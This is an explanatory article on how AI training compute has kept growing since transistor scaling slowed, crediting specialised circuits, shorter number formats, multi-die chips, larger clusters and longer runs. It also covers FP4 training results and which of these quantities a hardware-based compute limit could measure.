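# How AI compute keeps growing without smaller transistors, and how long hardware limits on AI can last

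## Counting AI compute, and what smaller transistors used to do for it

AI compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train and run an AI model. Today's leading models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of stored numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the program's output improves, and nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data. Companies therefore spend heavily on the hardware, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to certain countries.

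For decades, computers became faster mostly because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, the electrical switches that make up a chip. Around 2004, shrinking them lost much of its effect on speed. AI compute kept growing because designers built chips for the arithmetic AI uses, put more silicon into each processor and connected very large numbers of processors. Anyone forecasting AI needs to know how far those methods can go without better transistors, and so does anyone drafting a law that limits chips, clusters or training runs, since the law may have to outlast several generations of hardware.

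### Operations and speed

An operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed.

How quickly a chip performs operations depends on the number format, which sets how many bits (zeros and ones) hold each number. The 16-bit format FP16 can represent at most 65,536 different values, and the 8-bit format FP8 at most 256. Shorter formats make the arithmetic less precise but leave less data to store and move. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that halving the bits usually doubles the speed of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI hardware, notes that developers have moved towards shorter formats as new chips supported them.

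Chip speeds can be compared only if both the number format and the type of arithmetic, "dense" or "sparse", are given. The datasheet for the H200, a GPU from Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, lists an FP16 speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second (NVIDIA, 2023). A footnote adds "With sparsity," which means the figure applies only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, so that the chip can skip them. The peak for ordinary dense arithmetic is half as high, at 989.5 trillion. Switching from FP16 to FP8 doubles the dense peak to 1,979 trillion.

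Even the dense figure is a theoretical maximum, and real jobs run below it, partly because memory can supply data only so fast. The H200 reads 4.8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, or 2.4 trillion FP16 numbers. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip has to use each number in about 400 operations. If a job uses each number fewer times than that, the units sit idle while they wait for data. Utilisation is the share of peak operations that a job achieves.

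### From one chip to a training run

A die is a single piece of silicon. An AI chip contains one die or several in a package, usually with memory beside them. NVIDIA offers the H200 in servers that hold four or eight chips with fast links between them. A cluster is many servers networked to work on one job, and a data centre is the building that supplies them with electricity and cooling. One thousand H200s fill 125 eight-chip servers and can together perform just under 10¹⁸ operations a second at peak. At up to 700 watts each, the chips alone can draw 700 kilowatts.

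Four numbers then give the compute of a training run:

**compute of a run = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Suppose the thousand H200s train a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation, a percentage chosen for illustration.

1,000 × (989.5 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The answer would be 2.3 × 10²⁴ at 30% utilisation and 3.8 × 10²⁴ at 50%. An outsider who knows exactly which chips a company owns and how long it used them can still be wrong by a wide margin without knowing the utilisation.

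Because the formula multiplies its factors, an increase in one can make up for a shortfall in another. Two thousand chips at half the speed do the same work in the same 90 days, if utilisation doesn't fall in the larger cluster. Analysts often compare mixed fleets by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the H200's 2022 predecessor) that would have the same computing power.

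### What shrinking the transistor used to bring

Manufacturers call each generation of chip production a process node and name it in nanometres. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, but the name no longer corresponds to a physical length. If "3 nm" and "2 nm" were real lengths, the step between them would fit 2.25 times as many transistors into the same area. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, says logic circuits on its 2 nm process N2P are 1.2 times as dense as on its 3 nm process N3E.

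Two regularities made shrinking transistors valuable, and people often confuse them. The first, Moore's law, is about the number of transistors on a chip. As the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains, it began as an observation about the most economical rate at which industry could add them. Only later did it come to stand for faster computers in general. More transistors do not by themselves make a processor faster or keep it cool.

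Dennard scaling supplied that part. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers divide all the dimensions of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ, the circuit switches κ times faster. Its power and area both fall by a factor of κ², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Designers could fill the freed space with more transistors and run all of them at a higher clock speed (the rate at which a processor steps through its work), while the cooling problem remained "essentially unchanged."

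A typical generation had a κ of about 1.4. The table shows one such step, first with the voltage falling as Dennard and colleagues prescribed, then with the voltage unchanged.

| After one generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | 2× | 2× |
| Switching speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | 0.36× | 0.71× |
| Power of a full die at the higher speed | 1× | 2× |
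| Work per second for unchanged power | 2.7× | 1.4× |

The right-hand column roughly describes the industry in the mid-2000s. The energy of a switch depends on the square of the voltage, so most of the saving had come from lowering the voltage. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. This leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Thresholds started near 800 millivolts, where the leakage was too small to matter. By the 90-nanometre node, leakage had begun to affect the power of the whole chip, according to the National Research Council, and voltages almost stopped falling. Dennard and colleagues had reported in 1974 that this relationship between leakage and threshold voltage was the one property of the transistor that did not scale.

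When the change came, the hottest processors were already near 130 watts, about the most heat that air cooling could remove, so they had no room to use more power. Designers had been raising clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone allowed, by giving the chip less to do in each clock cycle. Single-processor performance had been growing about a hundredfold per decade, but the council's committee put growth after 2004 at about twofold per decade.

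### Why designers went parallel, and why AI could follow

Transistor counts were still rising, so designers looked for another way to use them. They found that several simple processors on one chip could do more work for the same power than one complex processor. In the council's comparison, which adjusted for differences in manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as its much older i486 but used 23 times the power. A designer could therefore run 23 of the simpler processors on the power of one Pentium 4 and get nearly four times as much done.

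That sum works only if the job divides into 23 pieces that can run at once. In 2011 most software did not divide like that, which worried the committee because it saw no alternative to parallel hardware for sustaining growth and knew of no generally good way to program such hardware.

Neural networks largely avoid the problem because their main task is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry of the product, the computer takes a row from the first grid and a column from the second, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the results. No entry depends on any other, so separate circuits can work on all of them at once. Multiplying two 4-by-4 grids takes 64 multiply-and-add steps (16 entries, four steps each). In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits made for this purpose, which did all 64 in one clock cycle.

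Real models use far larger grids. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices produces 16.8 million entries and takes about 137 billion operations, which an H200 at its dense FP16 peak would finish in a seventh of a millisecond. The calculation also uses every number 4,096 times. A chip that stores the numbers near its arithmetic units can therefore do well over the roughly 400 operations per number needed to avoid waiting for memory. Few other large computing jobs suit parallel hardware as well as matrix multiplication does, which is a large part of why AI compute could keep growing after clock speeds stalled.

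### The largest die a machine can print

A bigger die has room for more arithmetic units, which can add speed, but manufacturing limits its size. A lithography machine shines light from a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, one rectangle at a time. On current machines the rectangle measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and a die made in a single exposure cannot be larger. Del Sozzo and colleagues recount that Nvidia's GPUs often came close to that size, and that the company turned to chips made of more than one die with its Blackwell generation in 2024. Smaller dies also have an economic advantage because a larger share of them are free of defects.

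The limit on die size will soon tighten for the finest patterns. The newest lithography machines, called High-NA, print smaller features but expose only 26 by 16.5 millimetres at once (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). Manufacturers can stitch two exposures together, but the two must be aligned very exactly. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, has started an initiative with TSMC to develop larger masks, which would remove the need for stitching. It aims for a pilot line by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume from 2030. So for some years, better transistors may come with a smaller maximum die, which gives designers another reason to join several dies in a package.

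### What a new node still delivers

Shrinking transistors still improves chips. TSMC's 2-nanometre family entered volume production in 2025, and the company says that N2P, one of its versions, offers 18% more speed than N3E at the same power, or 36% less power at the same speed, with 1.15 times as many transistors across a whole chip. A designer cannot get both the speed and power gains in full. Choosing the speed gain and filling a die of the same size gives about 1.36 times the work (1.15 × 1.18) for roughly 15% more power. Under Dennard scaling, a generation gave about 2.7 times the work for no extra power.

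The power saving is the more valuable improvement. A chip that needs 36% less power for the same work does 1.56 times as much work per watt, which matters a lot to a data centre owner with a fixed electricity supply. But these are the manufacturer's figures for its own product, and a finished AI chip may gain less because it also spends energy on memory and on links to other chips.

The next steps on the roadmap are similar in size or smaller. A16, a variant of N2P that delivers power through the back of the wafer, should add 8 to 10% in speed or save 15 to 20% in power. TSMC expects to begin mass production around the end of 2026, with the first products about a year later, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). The full successor node, A14, is due in 2028, and TSMC promises up to 15% more speed or 30% less power than the first version of its 2-nanometre process.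 Over the past two decades, the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled in well under two years on average, which is too fast for gains of 10 to 20% in transistor speed to explain.

### What is left for a rule to measure

A government that wanted to limit AI compute might once have thought it enough to control the process node. Smaller transistors made computers faster, and few factories could produce such transistors. These controls still raise a rival's costs, especially for electricity, but they no longer cap its compute, because a developer with older chips can buy more of them or run them longer.

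A rule could also use other quantities from the compute formula. Peak speed per chip appears on a datasheet, and US export rules already rely on a measure built from it. The number of chips is harder to establish because someone has to find and count them. Utilisation and time leave no trace in the hardware, so a limit on total operations depends on the developer's records or close observation of the run. Limiting any one of these factors leaves a developer free to increase the others, so a regulator has to consider which it can measure reliably and how much compute a developer could still assemble by raising the rest.

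## Dividing past growth among its sources

Compute is the product of several factors, so its growth is the product of the growth in each. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined computing power of the shipments doubled. The average chip must therefore have been about 21% faster, since 1.65 × 1.21 ≈ 2.

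Adding the two percentages gives 86%, while the total grew by 100%. Logarithms do add up, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Each factor's share of the growth is then:

**share = log(factor) ÷ log(total growth)**

Here log 1.65 ÷ log 2 is 0.72, so 72% of the growth came from more chips and 28% from faster ones. These shares only divide up the growth that happened. They don't measure how much growth the faster chip caused, because without it Google might have ordered more of the old one.

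### How fast a single chip has improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. For each property, they fitted a curve that grows by the same percentage every year, once for all the GPUs and once for only the best chip of each year.

| Property | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Growth per year, best chip of each year |
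|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 68.7% |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years | 29.6% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years | 22.7% |
| Rated power | 4.6% | about 15 years | 8.6% |

Speed grew much faster than price or power, so FP16 speed per dollar rose about 41% a year across all the GPUs. The price figures are the least reliable, because Nvidia rarely publishes prices and the team had to leave out about a third of the chips.

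The steady 62% growth rate includes a large jump in FP16 speed. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the team used the FP32 speed for older chips. FP16 circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017 then raised the best chips' FP16 speed roughly tenfold. Part of the FP16 trend therefore comes from the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's earlier studies estimated FP16 growth at only 36% a year. Over ten years, that rate gives about a 22-fold gain, while 62% a year gives about 125-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between the estimates. Epoch AI included about 170 devices from several makers, including some devices that few people use. It also fitted separate trends for tensor cores and for ordinary circuits, so neither trend included the jump from one to the other. Estimates of AI developers' compute should include that jump, because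 developers did move their work to tensor cores.

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a much higher number. According to The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*, the journalist Christopher Mims used the name in 2020 for the observation that AI chips more than double in performance every two years, which is more than 41% a year. By 2024 Nvidia was presenting a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year.

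The 2024 version compares the P100 of 2016, which does 19 trillion FP16 operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, which does 20,000 trillion, but at FP4 and with sparsity. Removing sparsity halves the B200's figure, and going back to FP16 halves it twice more, to about 2,500 trillion. The like-for-like gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. That is still well above 62%, partly because the P100 belonged to the last generation before tensor cores and the B200 contains two dies.

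Del Sozzo and colleagues object mainly to using mixed number formats for forecasting. A developer who can use FP4 gets the extra speed, but designers cannot keep halving the number of bits.

### Nvidia's own breakdown

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has divided the company's performance gains by cause. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he compared the K20X of 2012, which performs 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he extended the comparison to the B200. The factors below are his, and the shares come from applying the logarithm formula to them.

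| Source of the gain | Factor up to the H100 | Share | Factor up to the B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions (more arithmetic per command) | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Second die | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | | 4,800× | |

The products agree with the chart, where the H100 is 1,015 times as fast as the K20X and the B200 about 5,100 times. But Dally measured the peak speed of running a finished model, using the shortest number format each chip offered. The H100 figure also assumes sparsity. Without it, the gain is about 500-fold, and the process accounts for 15% of that.

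Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* reports that shrinking transistors had "little impact" on these gains. They did contribute less than the other factors, but a chip 2.5 times as fast is still a large improvement. The article also credits the 12.5× gain to the H100's Transformer Engine, a feature that switches between number formats, but Dally's slides attribute it to complex instructions, which Nvidia had added over several generations.

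Some of the gain that Dally credits to design may belong to newer processes, which supplied the transistors for the new circuits. The slides allow a partial test, because they list the size and energy use of different circuits on a single, old 45-nanometre process. On that process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier and adder take up 11,884 square micrometres, while an 8-bit multiplier and 32-bit integer adder take up 419. The same area therefore holds 28 times as many of the smaller pair, and each of their calculations uses about a fifteenth of the energy.

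Complex instructions also save energy without a newer manufacturing process. A GPU spends about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) fetching and preparing an instruction, while one FP16 multiply-and-add uses 1.5, so arithmetic uses about 5% of the energy. An instruction that multiplies small matrices raises that share to 79%. These savings are close to the factors of 16 and 12.5 that Dally credits to design, so design seems to deserve most of that credit.

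The split between the two design factors is less certain. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so moving from 32 to 8 bits should increase it by a factor of only 4. Dally's factor of 16 is closer to the energy saving. Using 4 instead of 16 would halve the share attributed to number formats, to 20%, and attribute the difference to other circuit changes. The share attributed to the manufacturing process would stay at 13%.

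The objection is stronger for the number of circuits on a die. Dally lists four processes up to the H100, at 28, 16, 7 and 5 nanometres, but gives no derivation for the 2.5×. If each of the three steps had doubled the number of transistors in a given area, as a classic shrink did, the H100's process would fit eight times as many as the K20X's. Crediting the process with all of this eightfold increase raises its share to 30%. This is generous, since it assumes that speed rose in proportion to the number of transistors.

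No formula can divide the credit exactly when a gain depends on both more transistors and a better design, so it may be more useful to estimate what each would have achieved alone. On the generous assumption, the old design on the new process would have gained 8-fold. The new design on the old process would have gained about 125-fold, or 400-fold if the new process contributed only Dally's own figure of 2.5×. The new design might run too hot on the old process to reach that speed, because older transistors use more energy. Even so, a country limited to old processes would lose much less than one limited to old designs.

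By Dally's factors, the manufacturing process made the B200 only 1.2× faster than the H100, while the shorter number format and the second die each doubled the speed. Dally estimates that efficiency has risen 1,250-fold since 2012, a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that power per chip rose about fourfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates will continue, since shorter formats and extra dies may soon bring smaller returns.

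### More chips or faster chips?

Faster chips account for only part of the growth in AI compute, because developers have also been buying far more chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Total FP16 speed grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed equally. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold.

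Two of the machines show the same split. Summit, a US government system that led in January 2019, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, led in March 2025 with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, and each is about 7.9 times as fast at dense FP16 (989.5 trillion operations a second against 125 trillion), which makes Colossus about 57 times as fast overall.

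A 57-fold gain in just over six years is only 1.9-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold trend. The two-machine comparison starts from Summit, which was unusually large for its time, while the trend uses all the systems in the top ten. A growth rate calculated from only the first and last machines can mislead if either was an exception.

The equal split also depends on which systems and number formats the analyst includes:

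| Systems and speed measure | Total growth per year | Number of chips | Speed per chip | Share from more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners, 16-bit | 2.54× | 1.60× | 1.60× | 50% |
| All owners, fastest of 32, 16 or 8 bits | 2.55× | 1.46× | 1.77× | 40% |
| Companies only, 16-bit | 2.69× | 1.82× | 1.50× | 60% |
| Companies only, fastest of 32, 16 or 8 bits | 3.00× | 1.83× | 1.65× | 55% |

Measuring each chip in its fastest format counts a move from 16 to 8 bits as a speed gain, which raises the contribution of chip speed. Looking only at companies raises the contribution of chip numbers, because companies expanded their systems faster than governments and universities did. The company rows are the better guide for forecasting leading AI models, since companies do nearly all the large training runs.

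Speed per chip grew faster in these systems than the 1.38-fold a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips in general. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to leading supercomputers using leading chips. Their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and less than 4% of Google's TPUs, so including the missing systems could change the split.

### Time and money

The compute used in training runs has grown faster than the computing power of the machines, because developers also train for longer. Epoch AI found that in the largest training runs since 2018, speed per chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, more chips for 41% and longer runs for 33%. Starting the data one year earlier, in 2017, raises the growth in speed per chip to about 1.6-fold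 a year. Using the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest raises the share due to more chips to 48%.

A few unusual models can also distort the overall trend. Epoch AI leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go, because they used most of their training compute for simulated games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

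The same growth can also be divided between higher spending and better performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The figures cover different periods but are roughly consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. On these figures, about three quarters of the growth came from spending more and one quarter from getting more for each dollar.

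That spending paid for more chips and longer runs, so adding a share for money to the shares for chips and time would count the same growth twice. It also paid for part of the increase in speed. The speed of the best Nvidia chip grew 68.7% a year, while its price grew 22.7% a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher prices account for about two fifths of the extra speed. An analyst who counts chips would attribute all of that speed to better hardware, while one who counts money would attribute those two fifths to spending.

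The figure of 1.49 should also be treated with caution. Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it and multiplied its speed by the number of bits in the number format, so that a shorter format alone would not count as progress. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The three years of data therefore contain essentially one large step, and the 90% confidence interval for annual growth runs from 36% to 66%.

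Chip prices also include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. One reason is that Epoch AI priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas most buyers of Nvidia chips also pay Nvidia's margin. If that margin shrank, performance per dollar would rise with no change in technology.

Smaller transistors contributed roughly 6% to 13% of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The lower figure uses Dally's factor of 2.5 in a decade, or about 10% a year, and the higher one uses the generous factor of 8, or about 23% a year. Both are compared with 5-fold annual growth in training compute. The shares are rough because the periods don't match exactly, and they leave out the extra chips that a data centre can run when each needs less power.

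The compute used in leading training runs has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about 6-fold in 2023. Training compute that grows 5-fold a year doubles each year relative to that supply. If training time grows 1.53-fold a year, the remaining 1.3-fold growth has to come from using a larger share of the world's AI compute for each leading run.

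Neither source can continue for long. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which extending them will no longer be worthwhile. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. They can still increase their share, but once they hold most of that compute, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can produce chips.

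Most of these training figures are outside estimates, because companies seldom publish them. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, has said that public estimates for its Claude models have typically been too high. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. About 32,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If the estimates for recent models are too high and those for older ones are not, the true growth rate is below 5-fold.

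### What peak specifications cannot show

Nearly all the chip and supercomputer trends above use peak speeds from datasheets. Peak speeds are available for every chip back to 2007, while no single practical test covers them all. But Nvidia calculates peak speeds at the "boost" clock speed, which a chip can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Rated power is also an unreliable measure of electricity use. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it is generally about two thirds of a chip's maximum draw.

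Software can make the same chip faster without changing its datasheet. In MLPerf, a standard set of AI speed tests, software alone made the A100 (the H100's predecessor) up to 2.5 times as fast in two and a half years, according to Dally's 2023 slides. Some of that gain would appear as higher utilisation in a real training run. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, but it had figures for only 22 models and left the effect out of its breakdown. Poor software can also keep a chip from reaching its potential. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X, despite its higher peak speed, was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training.

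Memory is the other large omission. Across all the GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, FP16 speed grew 32.5% a year relative to memory bandwidth, so the number of operations a chip must do per number loaded to run at full speed doubled about every two and a half years. Large matrix multiplications can still meet that requirement, but much of the work of running a finished model cannot. Pilz and colleagues give the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China. Its peak speed is about a seventh of the H100's, but it does some of this work about as well because its memory is fast.

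## Getting more from a chip on the same process node

Three Nvidia chips show how much a designer can gain with almost no help from smaller transistors. TSMC makes the H200 on a process called 4N, and the B200 and B300 on a closely related process called 4NP. The figures below come from Nvidia, and the speeds are for dense arithmetic.

| | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
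| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 208 billion |
| FP8 speed (10¹⁵ operations a second) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| FP4 speed (10¹⁵ operations a second) | – | 10 | 15 |
| Memory | 141 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |

When each chip uses its shortest number format, the B300 is 7.5 times as fast as the H200. The second die accounts for a factor of 2, the move from 8 to 4 bits for another 2, and extra FP4 circuits in the B300 for 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.25 probably reflects the 104 billion transistors on each Blackwell die, against 80 billion on the H200's. The B300's maximum power is twice the H200's.

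### Many processors, larger instructions

A GPU consists of many nearly identical processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The B300 has 160 of them. Each contains 128 cores for general arithmetic, four tensor cores for multiplying matrices and a small memory of its own. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that many cores inside a multiprocessor execute the same instruction at once on different numbers, while other multiprocessors can be executing different ones.

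Adding multiprocessors increases a chip's speed almost in proportion if the job divides into enough pieces, but it increases area and power in proportion too. Each die in the B300 is already about as large as a lithography machine can print, so a designer who wants more multiprocessors on the same process has to make them smaller, remove something else or add another die.

Tensor cores get more out of the same area by doing more work per instruction, which spreads the overhead of about 30 picojoules over more arithmetic. Dividing Dally's energy figures for the old 45-nanometre process by the number of multiply-and-add steps shows the saving:

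| Instruction | Multiply-and-adds | Energy for arithmetic | Total energy per multiply-and-add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ |
| Four pairs of numbers, multiplied and summed | 4 | 6 pJ | 9 pJ |
| Two 4×4 matrices (the first tensor core) | 64 | 110 pJ | 2.2 pJ |

For each step, the matrix instruction needs about a fourteenth of the energy of the single one.

A tensor core also moves less data. Sixty-four separate multiplications would need 128 input numbers, but the two 4×4 matrices contain only 32, and the tensor core uses each one four times. On the same older process, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory nearby takes 5 picojoules, more than the 3.7 needed to multiply two such numbers. Reading it from a large memory elsewhere on the chip takes about 50 picojoules, and reading it from a separate memory chip takes 640. Later tensor cores accept larger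 matrices, so they use each number more times. The B300 also lets two neighbouring multiprocessors share the inputs of one matrix multiplication.

Tensor cores speed up only matrix multiplication, so as they get faster, the rest of the work takes a growing share of the time. Language models contain a step called attention, which weighs how relevant each earlier piece of text is to the current one and requires many exponentials. The B200's FP8 speed is 2.5 times the H200's, but it computes only 5 trillion exponentials a second, up from 4.5 trillion. Nvidia then raised that rate to 10.7 trillion in the B300, an improvement that does not show up in the chip's headline speed.

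Larger instructions can improve efficiency only a little further. In his 2026 talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally put the instruction overhead of current GPUs at about 11%. Eliminating that overhead would allow only about 12% more arithmetic for the same energy.

### Fewer bits per number

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. A multiplier for numbers half as long therefore needs roughly a quarter of the energy. The wires and memories that supply it improve less, because they can carry only twice as many of the shorter numbers. In practice, halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed.

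The drawback of short numbers is that they can represent only a few values. An FP4 number can only be zero or 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. The numbers in a neural network can be thousands of times smaller than these, so the chip stores them in groups, each with a shared scaling factor. If the largest number in a group is 0.03, dividing by a scaling factor of 0.005 turns it into 6, the top of the range. Another number in the group, 0.012, becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and is converted back to 0.010. A third, 0.001, becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero.

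One unusually large number can cause the small ones that share its scaling factor to be rounded to zero, and smaller groups reduce how many numbers this affects. FP8 covers a wider range of values than FP4, so some FP8 methods use one factor for an entire matrix. The industry standard for 4 bits, MXFP4, gives every 32 numbers a factor that must be a power of two. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses groups of 16 and a more precise 8-bit factor, plus a second factor for the whole matrix. Sharing an 8-bit factor among 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, so an NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits.

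Running a finished model in FP4 is easier than training one, because rounding errors during training can build up over hundreds of thousands of updates. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports the first large test of FP4 training. The team trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the stored numbers that training adjusts) on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. The FP4 model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The FP4 model did worse at coding, scoring 56.67% against 59.52%, though the team suspects that noise explains some of the difference.

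The team kept 16% of the model's main layers, as well as attention, in higher precision than FP4, and stored the master copy of the parameters in FP32. When they put every layer into FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. They also rounded some numbers up or down at random. A value of 2.4, for instance, has a 40% chance of being rounded up to 3 and a 60% chance of being rounded down to 2. The results average 2.4, so the errors tend to cancel instead of accumulating.

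NVIDIA later used the method to train a much larger model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. To compare the model with a 16-bit version, NVIDIA took copies of it at three points in training, switched them from FP4 to BF16, a common 16-bit training format, and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The FP4 model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies. The gap might have been larger if NVIDIA had trained a 16-bit version from the start.

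The loss gap seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap below 0.6% for a model with 8 billion active parameters and a larger gap for one with 3 billion. Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, but *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports a gap of about 1% with a different 4-bit format designed for AI chips such as Huawei's.

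*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods over long runs and found that short experiments can mislead. An 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in FP4 trained for more than 300 billion tokens before it diverged. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, the team's best method completed 1 trillion tokens with a gap below 1.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and below 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

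The gain in speed is much smaller than the datasheet suggests. A B200's peak in FP4 is four times its peak in BF16. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that training on that chip sped up 1.59 times with FP4 and about 1.33 times with FP8. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports about 20% for a smaller model.

NVIDIA's result is consistent with half the work running four times as fast and the other half unchanged, since 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6. On the same assumption, a 2-bit format that doubled peak speed again would raise the overall speedup to 1.78, only 11% more.

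Part of the unchanged half is the work of computing scaling factors and packing numbers into the new format, which better software can reduce. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's GB200. Each GPU processed 18,800 tokens a second in BF16, 27,600 with Nvidia's standard FP4 software, and 37,900, about twice the BF16 speed, with code that combined the packing with neighbouring steps. A version nearly as fast finished training with a loss 2.11% above BF16's, while a slower one, at 27,100 tokens a second, finished 0.87% above.

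For small matrices, the conversion can take more time than the faster arithmetic saves. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) found that some 8-bit multiplications ran slower than 16-bit ones once conversion was included. This is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, now a common design, because they divide each batch of tokens among many small sub-networks.

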